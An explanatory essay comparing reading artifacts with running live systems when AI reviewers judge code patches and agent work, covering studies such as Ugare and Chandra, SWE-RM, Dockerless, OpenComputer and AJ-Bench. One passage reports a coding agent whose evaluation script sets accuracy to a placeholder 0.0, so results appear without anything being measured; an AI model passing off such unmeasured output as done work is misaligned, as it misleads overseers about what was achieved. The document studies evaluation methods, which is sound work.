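# Reading the artifact versus probing the live system in AI review and audit

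## What it means to read a system and what it means to test it

A reviewer can judge a piece of software, a scientific result or an AI model in two ways. One is to read what people have written about it and the records it has left, such as source code, a manual, a paper or a log. The other is to make it do something and watch. Programmers call these static and dynamic analysis, and accountants make much the same distinction between going through the books and counting the stock.

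AI systems now do a good deal of this judging. They comment on proposed changes to code, search programs for security holes, check research papers and evaluate other AI models. Some are given only text and others a running system, which affects both what they can catch and the resources the check requires.

### A two-digit year in Django

Django, a Python framework for building websites, formats dates using letter codes, in which y stands for the two-digit year. Sam reported in *dateformat.y() doesn't support years < 1000*, a ticket on Django's public bug tracker, that the code went wrong for early dates. For the year 123, Django printed "3", while Python's own date library and PHP both print "23".

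Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, took two attempted repairs and asked an AI agent whether both would produce the same results on Django's tests. Each repair, or patch, comes down to one line. This is Patch 1:

```
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

It seems to pad the year to four digits and keep the last two, so that 476 becomes 0476 and then 76. Patch 2 takes another route:

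```
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

Here Python divides the year by 100, keeps the remainder and pads it to two digits, which also gives 76. An agent given a plain prompt reasoned this way and declared the patches equivalent.

The two patches do not behave the same way. Python has a built-in function called `format` that would do what the agent supposed. But Python looks up a name first inside the current function, then in the surrounding file, and only then among its built-ins, and this file, Django's *dateformat.py*, defines its own `format`. The local function expects a date, but Patch 1 passes it a bare number. The function wraps the number as if it were a date and searches the string "04d" for letter codes. It finds the d, which stands for the day of the month. The number 476 has no day, so Python stops with an error. In the current version of the file, the local `format`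 is about a dozen lines below the method under repair, and that method now contains the line from Patch 2.

Ugare and Chandra got the right answer from an agent by giving it a form that required it to trace what each test would do under each patch before reaching a verdict. The agent found the local definition of `format` and predicted the crash without running Django. Running Django once would have shown the same crash with any date, since Patch 1 fails for the year 2024 as well as 476. A bare Python prompt would use the built-in `format` instead, so typing `format(476, "04d")[-2:]` there would return 76 and seem to confirm the wrong answer.

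### The vocabulary

An *artifact* is anything written that describes or defines a system, such as the two patches or a server's log. *Static inspection* means judging a system from its artifacts without running it, as the agents did with the patches. *Probing* means acting on a running system and judging it from the response, for example by calling the patched method with a date. Barr, Harman and colleagues define testing similarly in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, as stimulating a system and observing how it responds. They count configuration settings and database contents as stimuli, along with whatever the tester types in, so the same input under a different configuration is a different test.

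A reviewer learns little from a response without knowing what the response should have been. The *specification* states what a system is supposed to do; Sam's ticket, with its "23", serves as one here. The *oracle* is whatever determines whether an observed behaviour is right, such as the "76" that a test expects for the year 476. A crash hardly needs an oracle, because almost everyone agrees that a crash is bad, but less obvious errors do need one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a leap-year function that returns "false" for 1900, which is correct, but only someone who knows the rule about century years can tell.

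Language models can now write oracles or act as oracles, and just over half of the work that Mughal and Bilal reviewed used no specification to reach a verdict. Some of these oracles treat the existing code's behavior as correct, so they detect later changes but miss any bug already in the code. For example, if the program wrongly returns "3", the test expects "3" and passes. AI-written tests are prone to this problem, according to earlier experiments cited in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026).

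*Ground truth* is the fact that the reviewer is trying to establish, which doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion. One example is whether Patch 1 passes Django's tests, and Ugare and Chandra settled such questions by running the tests. A *finding* is a reviewer's claim that something is wrong, such as "Patch 1 will crash". It is *raised* while it rests only on reading, and *confirmed* once somebody reproduces the crash.

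### What an AI reviewer has to work with

An AI reviewer is a language model, usually with tools, that takes in a piece of work and returns findings or a verdict. An auditor does the same kind of job, usually with a wider scope, such as the security of a whole system. A *verifier* only accepts or rejects a piece of work. It is execution-based if it runs the work and execution-free if it only reads it, like the agents in the Django case.

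Such systems receive very different inputs. *LLM-Based Agentic Systems for Software Engineering* (Tang and Runkler, 2026) describes two examples. GPTLens works entirely by reading and argument. Several auditor agents propose possible vulnerabilities in a program, with their reasons, and critic agents review and score the proposals. RESTSpecIT starts from little more than the name of a web interface, composes and sends requests, and uses the replies to work out what to send next.

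Ugare and Chandra's agents fell somewhere between these. They had a command line and up to 100 steps, and could open any file in the repository (the project's full collection of code), including the tests. They could not run the project's code, because the other software it depends on was not installed, but they could write small separate scripts to see how Python itself behaves. The researchers also disabled the commands that display a project's history so that no agent could read it.

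### From reading to probing by degrees

Reading and probing are therefore the ends of a scale, and the Django case looks different at each point along it.

A reviewer who sees only the patch cannot know which `format` the line will call. A reviewer with the full repository can find the definition, but may not look for it. In the experiments with the full repository, Ugare and Chandra traced many of the remaining errors to agents that had not followed every relevant path through the code.

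A log of an earlier test run would have settled the matter at once by showing the error message. A log is an artifact, so reading it is static inspection, but it records behaviour. The reader depends on the inputs the tester chose, on what the log left out, and on whether the software has changed since the run.

Running a copy lets the reviewer choose the inputs, but the copy has its own settings and, usually, made-up data. To find out whether a particular website has Patch 1 installed, and whether any of its pages ever prints a two-digit year, the reviewer has to examine the *deployed system*, meaning the software as it runs for its users with its configuration, permissions, data and dependencies. These circumstances matter a lot in security. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) points out that a protective feature in the code can still leave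 a hole if it is badly configured, and that outside libraries also introduce weaknesses.

A query to a live website returns a page or an error. It reveals nothing about the branches of code it did not reach, and those are often what the reviewer is worried about. Moving toward the live end of the scale therefore does not simply add information. A query can also alter the system, for instance by writing to its database, which reading never does.

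### What reading cannot settle

There is a mathematical limit on what anyone can work out from source code. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever, a question known as the halting problem. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would loop forever if the checker predicted that it would finish, and finish if the checker predicted that it would loop, so either prediction would be wrong.

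Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it computes squares. Given any program whose halting is in doubt, one can build a new program that first runs the doubtful one and then returns the square of a number. The new program computes squares exactly when the doubtful one halts, so a perfect detector of squaring programs would also solve the halting problem. The theorem also covers whether two programs always behave alike, so Ugare and Chandra asked the narrower question of whether two patches pass and fail the same tests in a given set.

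A language model is a program too, so the theorems apply to it. But they rule out only a method that is right about every program. A reviewer can still be right about most of the programs people write, or can answer "unknown" when in doubt. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for software-checking tools. For each program, a model had to answer that it always finishes, that it can run forever, or "unknown". The researchers sampled ten answers per program and treated any disagreement among them as "unknown". Scored this way, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have placed second and third in the competition.

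The models did much worse at showing why they were right. A model that judged a program could run forever also had to describe the endless path in a form that a separate tool could check. GPT-5 managed this in about 41% of the cases where its verdict was correct, and no other model in the study did better. Both leading models are now over a year old, so the gap may have narrowed. Checkable evidence still matters to anyone who receives a verdict based on reading, because without it they can't tell a correct answer from a confident guess.

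Running the program does not get around Turing's result. One that is still going after an hour might stop in the next minute.

### What testing cannot settle

Testing is limited by the number of possible inputs. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the example of a circuit in a university computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers, which allows 2^54 possible multiplications, or about 18 million billion. Each took only some tens of microseconds, but trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, and a tester could check only a negligible fraction, without knowing beforehand which ones would matter. This is the reasoning behind Dijkstra's often repeated remark that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

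People usually quote Dijkstra's line as a warning about tests, but in context it is also an argument for reading. He concluded that nobody can demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a closed box, and that the only hope is to take its internal structure into account.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that the word "never" is too strong, because a function with a finite set of inputs can be tested on all of them. For example, Python's dates run from year 1 to year 9999, so a computer can test Django's two-digit year method on every year in a moment. But those tests show whether the method is correct only if nothing besides the year affects the result, and one has to read the method to find that out.

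### Ground truth in four fields, and how to score a reviewer

Barr and colleagues treat ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and concede that nobody has one except in trivial cases. In practice, each field uses a weaker substitute.

For code, ground truth is whether the program does what it is supposed to do. Researchers mostly substitute test suite results, which are easy to obtain but only as good as the expectations in the tests. For security, ground truth is whether an attacker could really use a flaw to do harm, a stricter standard than whether the code looks unsafe. Hermann and colleagues surveyed 246 static security analyzers and found that the vulnerabilities these tools detect are rarely exploitable.

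In research, ground truth can mean whether a paper's data and code produce its reported number or whether its claim is true of the world, and the two are easy to confuse. A rerun can establish the first but not the second, because it can reproduce a mistaken result perfectly. For an AI model, ground truth is how the model behaves across the situations in which people will use it. A developer's document may state that a model refuses to help with burglary, and an evaluator may test a hundred such requests, but the ground truth also includes how the model responds to all the requests that nobody has tried.

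With an accepted ground truth, we can score a reviewer. Suppose that 20 of 100 patches are defective, and that a reviewer flags 25 patches, of which 15 are defective. *Recall* is the share of defective items that the reviewer flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags, here 10 of 80, or 12.5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are defective, here 15 of 25, or 60%.

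Which error is worse depends on the use. In the competition that Sultan and colleagues used, a tool lost 16 points for wrongly reporting that a program could run forever and 32 for wrongly reporting that a program would always stop.

Precision also depends on how common defects are, so precision measured in one setting is a poor guide to precision in another. Suppose the same reviewer checks 820 patches, of which 20 are again defective. If its recall and false-positive rate are unchanged, it still catches 15 of the defective patches but now flags 100 sound ones, and its precision drops from 60% to 13%.

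## The view that careful reading is enough

Most software maintainers judge a proposed change by reading the changed lines and thinking through what the new code will do. They usually accept or reject it without writing a new test. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) takes this practice as its model for AI review. If a language model can learn to read patches as a good maintainer does, much of the infrastructure for running code becomes an unnecessary expense.

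### What it costs to run other people's code

Before anyone can run a patch, someone has to install the right versions of the project's dependencies, work out which tests matter, and write a script that runs them and interprets the output. Developers usually pack the result into a Docker image, a self-contained copy of a working system that other machines can start. Xu and colleagues cite a figure of about seven minutes of human labour per issue, even with a language model helping. They also say that the runnable datasets of the time contained fewer than 5,000 real issues.

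Many changes come with no tests. Xu and colleagues selected about 365,000 small, clearly described pull requests (proposed changes) from Python projects on GitHub with at least 500 stars, and only 28% included tests. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dockerless* that private and legacy code is often harder to test because nobody can rebuild the environment it needs.

Running patches to judge them takes more computing resources when the scores are used to train a coding model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times and is trained toward the attempts that score higher. A batch of 64 tasks with eight attempts each requires 512 Docker containers to run at once, and some crash under the load. Trainers also need a time limit to stop patches that loop forever, but this limit causes some correct patches to fail because their tests are slow.

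A test suite returns only a pass or a fail, so two failing patches get the same mark even if one is nearly right and the other is far off. This gives a model trained on the results little to learn from. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) argue in *SWE-RM* that a reader can do better by scoring each attempt between 0 and 1. A reader can also follow any branch in the code, including error handling that no test triggers.

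### A form that makes the agent show its work

Ugare and Chandra got their agent to find the crash in the Django patch by making it fill in a form, which they call a semi-formal certificate. The form defines two patches as equivalent if the project's tests pass and fail in the same way under both. The agent first states, as its premises, which files each patch changes, how it changes them, and what the new tests check. For each test, it must then predict the outcome under each patch and give the path through the code that leads to that outcome. It must name any test whose outcome differs between the patches as a counterexample before it writes its conclusion.

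The certificate is in ordinary language, so no program can check it, but a person can check it more easily than a long transcript. It also makes the agent check things it would otherwise assume. In another Django case, one patch left out a change to the code that handles user sessions. An agent with a plain prompt missed the consequence, while an agent that had to fill in the certificate found the session tests and predicted that they would fail.

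Ugare and Chandra first tried the form on 170 pairs of patches. They picked hard pairs, including many in which the patches looked alike but only one fixed the bug. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the reader, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 88.8%, and the average number of steps rose from 10 to 28.

The form mostly reduced false alarms. The published percentages imply that 70 of the pairs behaved differently and 100 behaved alike. With the form, the agent wrongly reported a difference in 7 of the 100 matching pairs, down from 22 without it. It caught 58 of the 70 real differences, up from 55, so it still missed about one in six.

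The second experiment used 200 patches written by a coding agent, half of them correct. The reader had to decide whether each patch would pass and fail the same tests as the project's own fix, which it could see along with the tests. These are the accuracies that Ugare and Chandra report:

| What the model had to work with | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, with the problem and the patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
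| One call, plus the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| An agent exploring the repository, plain prompt | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| An agent exploring the repository, with the form | 91.5% | 93.0% |

A simple measure of the textual similarity of two patches reached 73%, with a cut-off that the researchers tuned on the same 200 patches. Without the form, Opus did no better when it was free to explore the repository.

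Ugare and Chandra traced the remaining errors to three causes. Sometimes the agent assumed what a function did without following it to the end, despite the instructions. Sometimes the function came from an outside library whose source was unavailable, and the agent guessed what it did from its name. And sometimes the agent noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that it would not affect any test.

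The form does not help every model on every task. In a sample of 90 usable bugs, models had to find the faulty lines behind a failing test. Opus found all the faulty lines within five guesses for 47.8% of the bugs with the form and 43.3% without it, while Sonnet did slightly worse with it. A completed form can also make a wrong answer more convincing. On one question about a Python project, the agent carefully traced five functions but missed later code that already handled the problem it had found, and it confidently gave the wrong answer.

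### Training a model to read

Other groups have trained models specifically to judge patches. Most measure the result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, each with hidden tests that determine whether a patch resolves it. Commonly, a coding model attempts each issue many times and the judging model picks which attempt to submit.

Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM on complete records of coding agents at work. They labelled each record by testing the final patch, then trained the model to read the record and answer YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. The records are so long that a version limited to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) could score only about one in eight, so the final model reads up to 256,000.

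Choosing among 32 attempts, SWE-RM raised the share of issues resolved by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, an open coding model, from 51.6% to 62.0%. For the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max, the share rose from 67.0% to 74.6%. A competing verifier that chose by running tests reached 54.6% and 67.6% with the same two models. Reading therefore worked better than execution here, though the tests were written by a model for this purpose.

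How much a reader improved selection was a poor guide to its usefulness in training. Two early versions of the reader improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but in reinforcement learning one supported steady progress and the other made training collapse. Shum and colleagues explain that selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, while in training every score affects what the model learns. The reader that made training collapse often gave failed attempts high scores and successful ones low scores, and its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

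In SWE-RM's reinforcement-learning experiment, a model trained on test results alone resolved 51.8% of the issues, and one trained on test results plus SWE-RM's score resolved 54.8%. The reward that produced the three-point gain therefore relied partly on running the code. A model trained on SWE-RM's score alone improved faster at first but ended up weaker, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the scores. On four other benchmarks, training on the score alone and training on test results alone produced about equal results.

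Xu and colleagues' reader, R4P, receives only an issue description and four candidate patches, and has to pick out the correct ones. The patches provide context for each other. If one reads a dictionary entry directly and another handles the case where the entry is missing, the difference may indicate a bug. Models that judged patches one at a time tended to be too lenient.

On a set of 1,340 patches, about half of them correct, R4P's verdicts were right 72.2% of the time. The model it was trained from scored 61.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special training, scored 72.7%. The patches came in groups of four, and R4P judged all four correctly in 41.8% of the groups, more often than any other model in the comparison. It took less than a second per patch on two graphics processors, while running the tests took an average of 50 seconds on a 64-core server.

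R4P misjudges more than a quarter of patches, but its verdicts can still be useful for training. Xu and colleagues trained a small coding agent with those verdicts as its only reward, and the share of issues it resolved on the first attempt rose by ten percentage points to 26.2%. Individual errors matter less in training than in review, as long as the scores favor correct patches on average.

### Checklists and questions

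In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) split the work between two models. An agent explores the repository and writes a checklist for the issue, with items weighted from 1 to 3. The items cover, for example, whether the patch meets the stated requirements, changes more than it needs to, or weakens existing tests. A second model then marks every candidate patch against the checklist without running the code. The score is the weight of the items passed divided by the total weight.

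Raghavendra and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder attempt each issue 16 times. Checklists written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 selected a correct patch for 54.2% of the issues, compared with 39.6% for random choice and 65.6% for perfect choice. Tests written by the same model selected a correct patch for 49.0%. A generated test is useful only if it runs without errors and separates good patches from bad ones. For patches from the weaker Qwen3-32B, the checklists' success rate was 40.6%.

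This study also has the most direct evidence that a reader can notice what tests miss. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the official tests but scored badly on the checklist. Of the failed items, 54% identified something worthwhile, most often an unhandled edge case or a fix that left the underlying cause in place. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise mistaken. But GPT-5 made these judgements, using the official fix and tests as its reference. Nobody reproduced the alleged defects, so in the previous section's terms they are raised but unconfirmed findings.

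Dockerless, which Zeng and colleagues released in June 2026, also explores the repository, but to answer questions about a particular fix. It starts from the issue and a *reference patch*, a fix already known to be correct. It uses these to write two to four questions, such as where the fix must take effect and what else could break. A separate agent searches the code for the answer to each question with read-only tools. The model then uses the answers to score the candidate fix.

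In one example, a candidate patch for the colour of a label in the plotting library Matplotlib was correct but looked quite unlike the reference. An earlier trained reader, which did not look at the repository, scored it 0.035 out of 1. Dockerless found that the patch covered both the horizontal and vertical axes and scored it 0.996.

Zeng and colleagues report accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. Dockerless reached 81.0% on patches for SWE-bench Verified, compared with 75.9% for GPT-5.4 without special training. With no questions, Dockerless reached 78.3%, so the search for evidence accounts for about half of its lead over GPT-5.4.

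They then used Dockerless as the reward in reinforcement learning. The resulting model resolved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, while an otherwise similar model trained on real test results, in full environments, resolved 62.4%. The results were also close on two harder benchmarks, at 50.0% against 51.3% and 35.2% against 35.7%. This is the best evidence so far for training without execution, but the starting model already resolved 60.6%, 47.7% and 35.3%. Neither reward improved the model much, and Dockerless did not improve it at all on the last benchmark.

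The time savings also depend on the reader. Dockerless took about three minutes to score an attempt, longer than running the tests. The difference hardly mattered, since the coding agent took about 38 minutes to make each attempt. Dockerless instead saves the work of building an environment for every project.

### The debt to executed tests

The obvious objection is that all these readers depend on execution somewhere. Every accuracy figure above comes from comparing the reader's verdict with executed tests. Three of the readers also learned from test results, and two had a correct answer in front of them:

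| Reader | Sees a known correct patch | Sees the deciding tests | Learned from test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugare and Chandra's agent (200 patches) | Yes | Yes | No |
| SWE-RM | No | No | Yes |
| R4P | No | No | Yes |
| Agentic Rubrics | No | No | No |
| Dockerless | Yes | No | Yes |

The objection is right, and it weakens some results more than others. A known correct patch exists only after somebody has solved the problem, so it is available when training a model on old issues but not when reviewing a new change. Checking whether a patch does the same thing as the correct fix is also easier than checking whether it is correct. The 93% is therefore weak evidence about ordinary code review, and Ugare and Chandra note that the need for tests limits where their method applies.

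Some of the readers also rely on execution more than the name "execution-free" suggests. SWE-RM reads the whole record of an attempt, which can include the output of programs and tests that the coding agent ran. In Agentic Rubrics, the agent that writes the checklists has a command line in a working copy of the project, and only the marking is done without one.

Readers are harder to evaluate on changes that have no tests, which were a large part of the reason for building them. They can't be scored in the usual way on those changes because there are no test results to compare against. Projects that test their code carefully may differ from those that don't, for example in how clearly they write it. A reader trained on test results can also learn to approve the kinds of bugs that the tests miss. Xu and colleagues add that a fixed reader may become less reliable as the coding agent it supervises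 improves, and they suggest recalibrating it periodically against real tests.

A defender of reading can accept all this and keep the economic argument: running tests once for a few thousand issues produces a reader that can judge patches in projects where nobody has built an environment. The Dockerless results support that argument, but they don't support giving up execution altogether, because it is needed to train the reader and to measure how often it is wrong.

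### Checking the agent's argument by machine

One way to depend less on such scores is to check the reader's reasoning. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had an agent answer a question about code in prose, then had a language model translate the answer into facts in Datalog, a simple logic language. A conventional program then checked whether the conclusion followed from those facts. If the agent says that a program uses a variable before giving it a value, its explanation fails unless the facts include a place where the variable has no value, a route by which its content travels through the code, and a place where the program uses it.

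Sistla and colleagues asked the agent 20 questions about whether two pieces of code were equivalent. It got eight wrong, and the check caught six of those. They also tested five explanations for each of 20 known uninitialised-variable bugs. People judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid, but the check could confirm only 18 of them, mostly because the translation left facts out. When the researchers repeated the translation five times and pooled the facts, the check confirmed 36, including at least one for 13 of the 20 bugs. The check is therefore informative when it confirms an explanation, but usually not when it fails to.

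The method has a significant gap. A sound explanation needs two links:

code ⇒ the agent's claims ⇒ the conclusion

Sistla and colleagues checked only the second link and left the first to future work. In one of their examples, an agent decided that two functions called `has_value` and `IsEmpty` must be opposites, because programmers usually name things that way. If a false claim like this gets into the list of facts, checking only the second link won't catch it.

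### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification starts with a mathematical model of what each instruction does, so claims about the program must follow from its text. Someone then writes a specification in the same mathematical language and a proof that the program meets it, and a separate program, the proof checker, checks each line of the proof. This is the strongest form of static inspection, since the program under review never runs. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because each proof concerns one particular program.

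A language model can write the proof, and nobody needs to trust the model. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that invented steps do no harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is small, and its own code has been verified. The obstacle used to be labour, because such proofs took experts years to write.

That has changed quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which its model Claude wrote in a project with the formal-methods company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). All the libraries are enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching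 for crashes.

Each library in OSS-Fuzz already has small test programs that pass arbitrary data to it. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic's project automatically turned these programs into specifications. Each specification requires the program to survive every input up to 64 MB, not only the inputs a fuzzer happens to try. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parsing library.

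EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these test programs. Unlike any amount of testing, the proofs establish that the compiled program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code).

The guarantee is also narrow. It covers only the parts of a library that the test programs reach, and it concerns only crashes, so an image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. Proving that the output is correct requires a more detailed specification. According to OpenNET, the project did this in at least one case, proving that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to the published standard for its data format.

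The proofs also assume that the processor and the operating system behave as the model describes. The processor here is a RISC-V chip, while most servers and personal computers use other designs, for which a compiler would produce different machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a Linux program on x86, which is far more common than RISC-V and harder to model. Because both projects work on compiled code, they avoid a large assumption that proofs about source code need in order to hold for the running program, which is that the compiler translated the source correctly.

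Other AI-written proofs are further removed from the software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer had Claude restate one of the company's software kits in a formal language, which led to 16 proposed fixes. The bugs were real, but a proof about a restatement applies to the original only if the restatement is faithful. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification firm, say that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the model and the specification. In a sense, this returns the work to the maintainer in the opening paragraph, who now has to read a specification as well as a patch.

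## The view that a finding counts only when it has been observed

A maintainer who has read a patch carefully has a prediction about what the code will do. On the opposing view, a prediction is not a good enough reason to reject a change, raise an alarm or approve an AI agent's work. The argument goes like this:

1. A review is meant to establish how a system behaves.
2. That behaviour depends partly on data, dependencies and configuration that are not in the artifact.
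3. A reader may share the author's mistaken assumptions.
4. So a reviewer should reproduce a claim about behaviour before anyone acts on it.

### Where the argument is open to attack

Maintainers sometimes reject code that works, for instance because nobody else can follow it, even though users care mainly about what software does. Some facts are also easier to find by reading code than by running it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes part of the record of a coding agent that was building an object detector. The agent drafted an evaluation script that sets the detector's accuracy to 0.0, with a comment that the real calculation should go there. Running that script would put a results file in the right place with a number in it. A tester might be suspicious of a zero but would not be suspicious of a placeholder of 0.6, and would have to read the code to discover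 that the accuracy was never measured.

The claim about outside conditions is harder to dispute. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) points out that the record of an agent's work can look complete and still conflict with the actual files, databases or web pages. Configuration files and library code are also artifacts that a reviewer can read, but this helps only if the reviewer can get them and knows which ones matter. A test run has a similar weakness, because it happens under one set of conditions, which may differ from the users' own.

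The Django patch shows the danger of shared assumptions. The agent misread `format`, presumably in the same way as the patch's author, and running the code would have exposed the mistake regardless of what either believed. But whoever writes a test also makes assumptions, and tests are sometimes wrong.

Reproducing a finding can also be impractical or unsafe. A fault that depends on rare timing may be real but never appear on demand, and reviewers should not run a command on a production database to find out whether it erases the data. Confirming a security vulnerability can mean attacking the system. A more defensible conclusion is that reviewers should reproduce the findings they can and report the rest as unconfirmed.

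### Checking an application's final state

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to create a collection called Papers in the reference manager Zotero, with a collection called Vision inside it. A judge could look at the agent's screenshots. It could also query Zotero's saved library to check whether Vision is directly inside Papers.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 tasks of this kind across 33 desktop programs. For each program, an AI agent wrote a checker that reads the program's state through the most reliable channel available, such as a browser's debugging interface, a program's internal database or a saved document. The agent under test works through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. When it stops, the checker runs the task's checks, about seven on average, on the same machine. The score is the share of checks that pass, and the task counts as complete only if all of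 them pass.

To compare this with judging from a record, Wei and colleagues had people assess 120 completed runs, then scored the same runs with the checkers and with a language model, using the same checklist for both. The checkers agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks and the model on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, at 97.3% against 92.2%, but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task.

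The model had a reasonable procedure. It read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked out the steps most likely to contain evidence for each item, and judged from the screenshots of those steps. It could ask for more screenshots if it needed them. But some of the evidence was barely visible or not on the screen at all:

- In a spreadsheet task, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent cells but typed both words into one. The two results look almost the same in a screenshot, while the workbook records exactly what each cell contains.
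- In a task that used a terminal, the decisive evidence was an error message and a missing output file. A screenshot shows only the part of the terminal that happens to be in view, and a missing file doesn't appear in it.
- Some programs hide settings in collapsed panels, so the agent can edit the wrong field without the screenshot showing it clearly.

The comparison favours the checkers in one respect, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks for which code could not reliably check every requirement. For example, a checker can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right two boxes. A judge that looks at the picture has the advantage in such cases.

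Checkers can also be wrong about the program they inspect. In one task, an agent had to import three photographs into the photo editor darktable, tag them and give them star ratings. The agent did this correctly, but the checker failed it on four of ten items. The checker looked for the tags in the database file *library.db*, but darktable now keeps tag definitions in *data.db*. The query produced an error, which the checker counted as a failure by the agent.

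Wei and colleagues looked for such errors by running 450 easier tasks and comparing the checkers' verdicts with those of a language model that inspected the run and its final state. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checker was wrong on 76 of them. An automated procedure repaired 68 of the 76. On the 120 tasks that people had judged, the repairs raised agreement from about 85% to 94%.

Even before the repairs, the checkers agreed with people more often than the model judge did, at 79%. But the repairs relied on a model's reading of each run. If the model and the checker made the same mistake, they would agree, and the procedure would not repair it.

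### Giving the judge access to the system

A fixed checker can test only for what its author thought of. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more flexible approach, in which a language model chooses its own checks. They collected 516 records of agents searching the web, managing files and databases, and using office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the environment as the agent had left it. The same model then judged the work twice, once from the record alone and once with tools for inspecting the environment. In the search tasks, the tools let it look things up on the web.

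The score was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and is high only when both are high. These are the results, out of 100:

| Judge | Record only | Record and tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

Access raised the scores of each of the two models that had it by about 13 points. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than two on tasks with the database Postgres, probably because it is easier to tell what a database command is supposed to do than to work out what happened to a slide from a record of mouse clicks. Letting DeepSeek take more turns with its tools improved its scores, but switching on its extended reasoning did not.

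Gemini 3 Pro did better by reading than GPT-5 mini did with tools, which complicates the case for observation. A model that reads well can therefore make up for a lack of access to the live system, at least compared with a weaker model that has it. All three models are about a year old, and the study does not show how much a stronger model would gain from the tools.

Two more recent systems, both called VeriCUA, also inspect the machine after an agent has finished. In *VeriCUA* (2026), which trains a judge to ask for evidence, the judge starts with the agent's action history and latest screenshots and answers success, failure or uncertain. If it is uncertain, a second agent investigates the unresolved points on the live machine and reports back. The other system, which *VeriCUA* (2026) presents as a form of exploration, looked in the machine's media store and found that an agent had recorded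 three clips when the user wanted one video. Two other judges had passed the run.

### Tests that are meant to fail

Judging an agent's task is easier in one way than judging an ordinary code change, because the instruction specifies what should be true at the end. A code change often comes with no such specification, so Meta has tried comparing the new version of the code with the old one.

Most automatically generated tests pass at first and protect against later mistakes. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe tests that are meant to fail immediately. They call a test a *weak catch* if it passes on the existing code and fails on the proposed change, and a *strong catch* if that failure also reveals a real bug rather than an intended change or a fault in the test.

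In the better of Meta's two methods, a language model infers the purpose of a change from its code, title and summary, then lists mistakes the engineer could have made. The system writes each mistake into a separate copy of the old code. It then generates tests that pass on the old code but fail on the faulty copies, and runs those tests on the real change. If the engineer made one of the anticipated mistakes, or something close to it, a test should fail.

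This method produced 811 tests for 617 changes, and 52 of the tests (6.4%) were weak catches. The rate was 2% or less for tests that Meta's existing tools generated without access to the change.

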